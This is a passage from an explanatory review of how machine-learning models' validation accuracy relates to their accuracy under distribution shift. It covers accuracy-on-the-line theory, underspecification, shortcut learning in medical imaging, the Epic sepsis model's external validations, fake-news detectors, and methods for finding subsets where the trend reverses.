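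The line can also survive a change in covariance. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies models that pass inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and learn only the final layer. The models differ only in how many random features they have. Once there are more features than training examples, error on the shifted data is exactly a linear function of error on the original data. The result holds for very large datasets and models with no penalty on large weights, and it clearly fails when there are fewer features than examples. It concerns squared error in predicting a number, so it does not explain the probit scale. It suggests that the same shift can give a line for models that differ only in size but no line for models trained in different ways.

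### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right, and make no assumption about the shape of the data. They define the dominance probability of two models as the share of images that the weaker one gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. If a model with 70 percent accuracy and a model with 80 percent accuracy made mistakes independently, it would be 14 percent. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9 percent for every pair and below 5 percent for 76 percent of pairs.

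If the dominance probability is zero for every pair of models, the models are ordered, so each gets right everything that the weaker ones do, and more. Three ordered models might have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent. The middle model gets right all the images that the weakest does plus another block, a tenth of the total, and the best model adds another tenth. A shift makes each block more or less common. If both blocks change by the same factor, the two steps in accuracy change by that factor too, and the three points stay on a line. The images that all three models get right may also become rarer, but that lowers all three accuracies equally.

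The blocks' probabilities need not all change by exactly the same factor. Mania and Sra found that, from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the probability of each block fell by at most 31 percent or rose by at most 38 percent, give or take less than one percentage point. They proved that, within these limits, the middle model must lie within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. When they allowed dominance probabilities of up to 5 percent, a numerical search gave a limit of 8.4 points.

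Ordering is not enough to produce a line unless the shift is also limited. Mania and Sra construct a case in which ordered models with accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent score 50, 90 and 90 percent after the shift. A limited shift is also not enough unless the models are similar. If the three models make mistakes independently, a shift as small as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 can change their accuracies to 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6 percent, which makes the middle model the worst.

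This account covers any type of model and any number of classes, and it allows an intercept. But it does not predict the slope, and its guarantee is much looser than the observed pattern, in which a probit line fits all 66 ImageNet models to within one point. Mania and Sra doubt that the probit scale is special, because two straight segments on the ordinary scale fit almost as well (an R² of 0.997 against 0.998). The Gaussian theorem, however, predicts a straight line specifically on the probit scale.

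Some models also stay on a line without meeting the conditions. Mania and Sra left out a 67th ImageNet model, an older type, because including it would have made the two datasets look far apart, even though it lay near the same line as the others. Between CIFAR-10 and its remake, some blocks of images became so much more common that the formula gives only a weak guarantee, yet the measured results lie very close to a line. Most of these blocks were small, and the proof allows some violations, but it does not explain why the fit is so good.

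The similarity account does better with models that leave the line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compares dominance probabilities for models with different effective robustness. Zero-shot CLIP and a large pretrained network called BiT had the highest values on both measures. These models were right on many images that more accurate models got wrong. Unusual mistakes do not guarantee robustness, though. A version of CLIP fitted to labelled data had no effective robustness, but its average dominance probability was slightly higher than that of another BiT network with one point of effective robustness.

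It is still unclear why ordinary models make such similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), which documented the similarity in image classifiers, left the question open, and so did Mania and Sra. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors are also correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. These patterns should make a common line more likely for successive releases from one company. However, neither paper measures dominance probabilities or tests for a line, and models that share mistakes can also fail together.

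### Shifts that neither account predicts

Both accounts leave open how often real shifts will produce a line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared models' accuracy on majority and minority groups and found a crescent-shaped curve. It became more curved as they strengthened a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. The curve appeared across different model designs and training lengths. A straight line fitted to weak models would therefore mispredict the minority-group accuracy of strong ones.

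Popular benchmarks may also make lines look more common than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious correlations, and shows that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets audited in the paper still showed a line, which suggests that they do not test for this kind of failure. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noise in the training labels can also break a line. A forecaster should not assume that a new deployment will have a line just because most benchmarks do.

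### What a forecaster would have to check

The conditions include that the new model has the same kind of pretraining data as the models used to fit the line, and that nobody chooses deployment inputs because the model fails on them, as adversarial users do.

With unlabelled deployment data, a developer can compare the covariance of the new inputs with that of the validation inputs. This is only a rough check, because the theorem concerns variation within each class, which can't be measured without labels. Developers may also be able to detect a line without labels by measuring how often models agree, although *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that the lines for disagreement and for error can have different intercepts.

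Similarity of errors is easier to check because it requires only the labelled validation set. The developer runs the old and new models on the same examples and counts those that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. A high count suggests that the new model may leave the line, but a low count is less informative. Mania and Sra's guarantee also requires a limit on how much each block of examples can change, and checking that requires labelled deployment data.

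Passing both checks is not enough to forecast the failure rate of a very accurate model. The dominance probability cannot exceed the stronger model's error rate, so it is at most 1 percent for a model with 99 percent accuracy, however unusual its mistakes are. Suppose three ordered models have validation accuracies of 97, 98 and 99 percent, and the shift is as small as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. Under Mania and Sra's formula, the middle model could still lie 2.3 points off the line through the other two, which is more than its validation error of 2 percent.

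## Equal validation scores, different results in use

Miller and colleagues found no usable linear relationship between models' validation accuracy and their accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. A developer who chose among their models by validation accuracy could have picked one that detected tumours well at a new hospital or one that did no better than guessing there.

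### Tumour detection at a new hospital

Each input is a small square cut from a microscope image of a lymph node, and the task is to tell whether the middle of the square contains tumour tissue. Miller and colleagues trained models on 302,436 squares from three hospitals. They measured ID accuracy on 33,560 other squares from those hospitals and OOD accuracy on 85,054 squares from a fourth. Half the squares in each set show a tumour, so guessing gives 50 percent.

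Models with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy had out-of-distribution accuracies from about 50 to 95 percent. A straight line fitted to all the models had an R² of 0.40. Averaging each model over ten training runs gave an R² of 0.39, so random variation between training runs does not explain the scatter.

One suspected cause is colour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a model can learn colour cues that hold only at the hospitals it was trained on. Another suspected cause is the small number of slides. All 85,054 squares from the fourth hospital come from ten slides, and squares from the same slide look alike, so they carry far less information than the same number of independent examples would.

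Miller and colleagues tested the second idea on photographs of cats and airplanes. They filled a test set of 10,000 images with altered copies of a few originals from each class. The models scattered widely around the line when there were one or two originals per class, but lay close to it when there were hundreds. Filling the training set with copies caused much less scatter, and two originals per class still gave an R² of 0.89. Some of the scatter on Camelyon17 may therefore come from measuring each model on so few slides.

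They also changed how the models were trained:

| Change in training | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Stopping early, judged on ID data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopping early, judged on separate OOD data | – | 0.46 |
| Random colour changes to the training images | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The colour changes imitated the differences between hospitals, and they also raised average OOD accuracy considerably. But single runs still varied a lot. All the models trained this way had high ID accuracy, so the tight trend may not extend to weaker ones. A developer also has to know in advance that colour will change.

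The validation score did not reveal the problem here, partly because the ID squares came from the same 30 slides as the training squares, so it did not measure performance on new slides, even from a familiar hospital. An early version of the iWildCam animal photographs had a similar flaw. Cameras take pictures in bursts, and a random split put pictures from the same burst in both the training set and the ID test set. Pretrained models then all had similarly high ID scores, while their OOD scores varied widely. The relation between ID and OOD scores became much clearer once the dataset's makers split the pictures by date. With Camelyon17, a developer could have trained on two of the hospitals and tested on the third, which might have revealed the scatter before release.

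### Many solutions to one training problem

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good scores on held-out in-distribution data. Those models may behave very differently on other data, and the process has no way to select the right one.

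Their simplest example is an epidemic. If each patient infects β people a day and stays infectious for D days, early case numbers grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Early data can determine this difference but not β or D separately. The rate is 0.3 both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20. In the standard model of epidemics, the shorter illness peaks with about 23 percent of the population infected at once and the longer one with about 58 percent. Holding back some of the early case counts for validation would not distinguish the two, because both fit those counts equally well.

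Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, which leaves much more room for models with equal validation scores to behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They then tested the copies on heavily distorted versions of the validation images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

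| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, it would not be unusual for one copy to get 15 percent and another 24. D'Amour and colleagues also report that validation accuracy was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the distorted images. That alone is not evidence against accuracy-on-the-line, because the copies' validation accuracies are almost identical, so there is little variation to correlate. The spread in the copies' scores on the new images matters more. On ObjectNet it is a fraction of a point, so a forecast from a line could still be good, but on pixelated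 images the same forecast could miss by several points.

Larger models have this problem too. For a bigger network pretrained on 300 million images, the standard deviation was only 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 on images with changed contrast, more than twice that of ResNet-50.

Underspecification also affects behaviour that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, in the same way to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. On sentences that paired a "he" or "she" with an occupation, the versions differed in how much they relied on gender instead of grammar. The correlation between a version's gender bias for each occupation and the share of that occupation's workers who are women ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

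Simple models can be underspecified too. Genetic variants tend to occur together in clusters, and a formula for predicting a trait usually includes one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues used data from mostly British people to build 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. The formulas did about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The correlation between the formulas' rankings on the two groups was only 0.135.

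A single model's validation score gives no sign of these differences in use, but training a second copy can give a hint. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16 percent of the ImageNet validation images despite having nearly the same accuracy. The hint is vague because frequent disagreement does not always mean a large difference in accuracy. On ObjectNet, the copies disagreed on 51 percent of images but were almost equally accurate.

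### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

In other cases the training data favor the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink improved its score on held-out images, so retraining with a new seed would probably produce the same defect. They call this a structural failure, to distinguish it from underspecification.

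In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured such a failure using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

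A network trained to detect pneumonia on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from either source, helped by the metal markers that technicians put in the corner.

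To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent and varied only how the cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out patients, both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
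| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced group had the lowest validation score but the best result in Indiana, and it was the only group whose validation score predicted its Indiana result well. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, but the gap between validation and Indiana scores was statistically significant for every unbalanced group.

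In this case, scoring the validation data by source did reveal a problem. When Zech and colleagues scored the original network on each source separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Either number would have predicted its performance at Indiana better than the pooled 0.931. But this check works only if the developer knows which groups to separate. Within Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different makers and had different pneumonia rates, and a network could tell their images apart perfectly. The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images by hand.

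A model's performance can drop even within the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 X-ray model had an AUC of 0.76 on the original group of patients and 0.67 on another group from the same institution, collected over a period that ended 11 months later.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health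 systems.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 percent), even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

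Much of the gap may come from what each side counted as a success. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition of sepsis. But hospitals buy the model to find patients whose sepsis staff have not yet noticed. A later evaluation, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), used only data from before patients with sepsis had received any treatment or tests, and the model did no better than chance.

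A larger held-out sample with the same labels would have repeated the error. Epic could still have found the problem in its own data. It had defined onset using the times of clinicians' actions, so it could have rescored the model using only what was known before those times.

Differences in definition do not fully explain why the first model's AUC varies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside evaluations of this model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition at four health systems and still found that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

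They mainly studied Epic's second version, released in 2022. The main changes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), are that hospitals train the new version on their own patients and that it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters after the new version went live. For each site, they found the risk score at which an alert would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

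| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed | Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Epic's figures predicted the AUC fairly well this time, though they were slightly too low for two sites. They were much less useful for predicting errors. The share of patients without sepsis who would trigger an alert varied fourfold between sites, and if Michigan had used MetroHealth's alert score of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients.

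The AUCs also leave out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model does better with infections that begin before admission, which are more common at Emory and MetroHealth, than with those that begin in hospital. They recommend that every hospital validate the model locally, and a hospital could check its own records for such differences before switching the model on.

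### A fake-news detector with a near-perfect score

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles on which studies routinely report scores above 98 percent. Verma trained a detector based on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on some topics and tested it on others. For comparison, he trained a much simpler linear classifier that uses only words and word pairs.

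The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the detector flags.

| | DistilBERT, average of five runs | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, familiar topics | 0.9999 | 0.993 |
| Unseen topics | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Unseen topics, original share of fake articles | 0.69 | 0.94 |
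| Unseen topics, best possible cut-off | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the run that Verma describes in detail, DistilBERT caught almost every fake article on the new topics but also flagged about 77 percent of the genuine ones as fake. A classifier that labeled every article fake would have scored 0.21, not much worse than DistilBERT's average of 0.26.

Part of the drop comes from label shift, since only 12 percent of the articles on the new topics were fake, compared with 46 percent of the whole collection after Verma removed duplicates. Restoring the original share of fake articles raises DistilBERT's F1 to 0.69, but calling every article fake would score 0.63 on that mix. A better cut-off would have recovered much of the loss, though finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics. The model with the higher validation score was clearly worse on new topics. The same reversal occurs across collections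 of models on some datasets.

The cause lies in how the articles were collected. All the genuine ones came from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones came from other outlets, so a model could learn to recognise Reuters' house style instead of judging whether a story was true. Verma had removed the agency's name and duplicate articles before training, but this made little difference. Even after he deleted the 1,000 most telling words, a simple classifier had an F1 of 0.93.

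Splitting the articles by date, a common way to imitate deployment, was falsely reassuring because DistilBERT scored 0.99 on the later articles, presumably because house styles had hardly changed. Simpler checks did reveal warning signs. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label scored 1.0, because the genuine and fake articles shared no subject labels. Another classifier scored 0.93 after training on just 543 articles, which is suspiciously few for learning to tell truth from falsehood.

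Verma also tried the detectors on LIAR, a separate set of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than always answering "real". The statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the articles, so the change in format may explain some of the failure.

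## Higher validation scores with worse results in use

In Verma's test, the fake-news detector with the higher validation score was much worse on new topics. If this pattern holds across a collection of models, the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy slopes downwards. In that case, a developer who releases the model with the highest validation score releases one of the worst models in deployment.

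### How a line can slope downwards

One cause is that models differ in how far they rely on a spurious correlation. Suppose that each input has two measurements. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, both before and after the shift. The second does the same in the validation data, but after the shift its two averages swap. Both scatter independently around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier gives the first measurement a weight of 1 and the second a weight of w. Its probit accuracy is

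(1 + w)/√(1 + w²) on validation data and (1 − w)/√(1 + w²) on shifted data.

If the second measurement keeps 80 percent of its strength instead of swapping, the probit accuracy after the shift is (1 + 0.8w)/√(1 + w²).

| Weight w on the second measurement | Validation accuracy | Accuracy if the second measurement weakens | Accuracy if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 87.8% | 76.7% |
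| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 50.0% |

After a reversal, the classifier with the best validation score does no better than guessing. The last gain of about one point in validation accuracy comes with a 17-point drop in accuracy in use. This doesn't contradict the Gaussian theorem, which applies only when the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. Here the shift changes a measurement that the classifiers use to different extents.

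The same reversal can also produce a rising line. If every classifier had w = 0.5 and they differed only in how much random error they added, those with higher validation accuracy would also do better after the shift. Whether researchers find a rising or falling line therefore depends partly on which models they compare.

### Retraining the tumour classifiers

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for an inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found little correlation. The dataset's makers had trained ten copies of an image network with different random seeds. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each copy, a linear classifier, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the training data, which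 gave 1,000 models.

They also wanted models that differed more from one another. For these, they trained 24 classifiers at a time on the same frozen network and penalised them for relying on the same features:

total loss = classification loss + 10 × overlap.

The overlap uses each classifier's gradient, a list of how strongly its output responds to a small change in each feature. For every pair of classifiers, the method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is high if both classifiers respond to the same features in the same way. Repeating this for every network, seed and training length gave another 24,000 models.

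Among the ordinary models built on one copy, ID accuracy varied little. But as the number of passes changed, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions for nearly every copy. The pattern was easier to see in the more varied models because they covered a wider range. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with ID accuracy up to a certain point, then fell.

Teney and colleagues judged these patterns by eye, sometimes from enlarged plots, and the clearest ones come from linear classifiers with an unusual training goal. The dataset alone doesn't determine the trade-off, since methods that build in extra task knowledge have beaten both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in this experiment.

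Teney and colleagues then trained models with standard methods on five other datasets and recorded both accuracies after every pass. For two of the datasets, they used worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime research abstracts | Assign a paper to one of 172 categories | Time period | Clear trade-off |
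| Waterbirds | Sort birds into two classes | Link between birds and backgrounds reverses | Inverse (worst group) |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Link between topics and toxicity | Trade-off after full fine-tuning, minimal if only the last layer is trained (worst group) |
| WildTime yearbook portraits | Classify as male or female | Time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the top |
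| WildTime hospital records | Predict readmission | Time period | Mostly positive |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset whose makers reversed the backgrounds on purpose, so an inverse relation there is not surprising. The research abstracts are better evidence because nobody designed that shift to mislead a model. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations in other groups' published results, including three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They think it is hard to estimate how often such relations occur, and six datasets are too few for a reliable estimate.

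### How choosing by validation score hides the pattern

Developers often stop training when validation accuracy peaks and then keep the versions with the best scores. These models all have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, so plotting them can't show whether accuracy in use rises or falls as in-distribution accuracy increases.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with their own tumour classifiers. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together, the falling patterns disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had seen the same vertical band in an earlier survey of many datasets and had reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A paper introducing a benchmark for spurious correlations tuned every method for ID accuracy and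 reported no correlation between ID and OOD results. All of its models had ID accuracies of 98 to 99 percent, so a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

In each training run on the research abstracts and Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues marked the version of the model with the best in-distribution score and the version with the best out-of-distribution score. The two were usually different, and a developer who saved only the first would then have discarded the version that did better on shifted data before anyone could test it there.

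Checkpoint selection can also make a forecast of OOD performance too high. A line fitted to early checkpoints may rise steadily, while the released model has trained past the point where OOD performance peaks. To notice this, a developer has to score every checkpoint of a run on labelled OOD data and look at each run separately, since differences between runs can hide the trend within each one.

### Memorised mistakes in the training labels

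Large training sets contain wrong labels, and a big enough network can memorise them along with the right ones. Sanyal and colleagues found that if the data also contain many features irrelevant to the task (nuisance features), models with higher validation accuracy can tend to have lower accuracy on data from a different distribution, the reverse of the usual pattern.

A wrong label contradicts the features that determine the class, so to fit it, the network has to use something else about that example, such as a stray detail in the background. The network ends up giving weight to many such details. This may do little harm on in-distribution data, but a shift that changes those details can cause many errors.

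In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST and trained small networks to separate digits below 5 from the rest. Colour matched the label for 35 percent of one group of training images and 70 percent of another, but for only 10 percent of the OOD images. They corrupted some of the training labels, then trained networks of different widths until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but tended to have lower OOD accuracy when more were wrong.

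Their larger experiment used about 400 networks and the satellite images on which Miller and colleagues had found a nearly perfect linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. They kept five types of object and chose the training images so that 90 percent followed a fixed pairing between object type and world region. They also corrupted each training label with 50 percent probability. The OOD images came from a later period and did not follow the pairing.

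| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half corrupted | Perfect | Negative |
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Half corrupted | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The regional pairing alone was not enough to reverse the line, because the networks in the second row had the same pairing and still gave a rising line. The third row suggests that memorising the wrong labels causes the damage, not merely having them in the data. That group included networks that had stopped training early, but also narrower networks and networks with a stronger penalty on large weights, so the comparison does not isolate early stopping. In a further test with corrupted labels but no regional pairing, the correlation was close to zero, so on these images the line reversed only when both problems were present.

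The theorem in the same paper covers a linear classifier and a shift that changes only the nuisance features. It has three conditions:

1. The classifier gives a sizeable but limited weight to each nuisance feature that it uses.
2. On average, the shift pushes those features against the classifier's weights.
3. The inputs lie close enough to the boundary between the classes for the combined push to carry them across.

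For an input that the classifier puts in the positive class, the probability that the shift flips the answer is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of nuisance features in use, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ is the average push against them, σ measures how much the push varies, and C is the highest total the classifier gives any input. Suppose every weight is 0.1, γ is 0.25, σ² is 0.001 and C is 1. Each nuisance feature then takes an average of 0.025 off the total, so 40 of them cancel the highest total. The formula gives no guarantee at k = 40, but at k = 42 it guarantees that about 95 percent of the answers flip.

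More training data can make this worse. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20 percent of labels flipped, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. The larger sets contained more wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. In the experiments by Miller and colleagues, by contrast, more data from the same source raised both accuracies together, along the same linear trend.

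The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues met it by moving each nuisance feature against the weights of the classifier they had just trained. As they turned the shift away from that direction, the rising line gradually returned. A random shift would rarely line up with the classifier like this, so the theorem describes a danger but not how often it arises. The satellite experiment is more worrying because nobody fitted the shift to each network, although half the training labels were corrupted, which few developers would accept.

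A developer can check for this problem without deployment data. Relabelling a random sample of the training set gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If the estimate is 5 percent and the model agrees with every training label, the model has memorised mistakes.

### Shifts that the popular benchmarks leave out

Spurious correlations can make models with higher validation accuracy do worse after a distribution shift, yet many benchmarks show the opposite. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that those benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift for revealing reliance on spurious patterns. In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo say that a spurious pattern has to reverse after the shift, or become much weaker relative to the noise, for a test to reveal that a model relies on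 it.

In the table of four classifiers, the ones that rely most on the second measurement do best on both ID and OOD data if that measurement keeps 80 percent of its strength. A researcher who saw only that shift would conclude that relying on the measurement was harmless. OOD performance does rise with ID performance under that shift, but that doesn't show what would happen after a reversal.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It would score well this way on held-out X-rays from the same collection, and on X-rays from a second hospital that also took its examples from treated patients. It would fail on untreated patients,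 who don't have a tube yet.

The line disappears when a shift makes such shortcuts harmful, so Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritize datasets without a line and look for natural events that break old patterns, such as a pandemic. But the absence of a line does not by itself show that a benchmark is good. On Camelyon17, for example, some of the scatter may come from the small number of slides.

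The benchmarks use real photographs, comments and X-rays, so it is reasonable to guess that harmful reversals in average accuracy are also rare in deployment, although researchers did not pick these datasets as a random sample of deployments. But the relation between validation accuracy and accuracy in use can be positive on average and still be negative for most of the data.

### A search for the images behind a failure

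Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect that looks for such data. It searches a labelled OOD dataset for a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse:

1. Train many different models on the ID data and measure their ID accuracy on the probit scale.
2. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. Enter 1 if the model gets the example right and 0 if it gets it wrong.
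3. Choose S, the number of examples to select, and give every example a selection value between 0 and 1.
4. Use the selection values as weights to calculate each model's accuracy on the subset.
5. Adjust the values step by step to minimise r + λ(S − total of the selection values)². Here r is the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset, and λ sets the penalty for selecting too many or too few examples.
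6. Calculate r again for models that played no part in the search.

The correlation r ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising line. Its square is the R² of a straight-line fit. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

Researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between the models' validation scores and their test scores was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images it was −0.60, so models with higher validation scores tended to do worse.

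Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on most of the images falls, if the gain on the remaining images is large enough. Suppose one model is a percentage point worse than another on the 55,000 selected images, which means 550 more errors. To be a point better overall, it must get about 1,264 more of the other 16,433 images right, a gain of 7.7 points. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see just the one-point improvement.

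Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, gave a similar result on a smaller share of the data. Across models trained on three locations, validation scores had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on a fourth location, but −0.77 with scores on a subset of up to 1,000 of that location's 6,122 images. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the other images looked more like the training data, with bobcats centered in the frame, in daylight.

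The size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied a great deal:

| OOD data | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from different photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
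| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs to sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

### Whether a free search would always succeed

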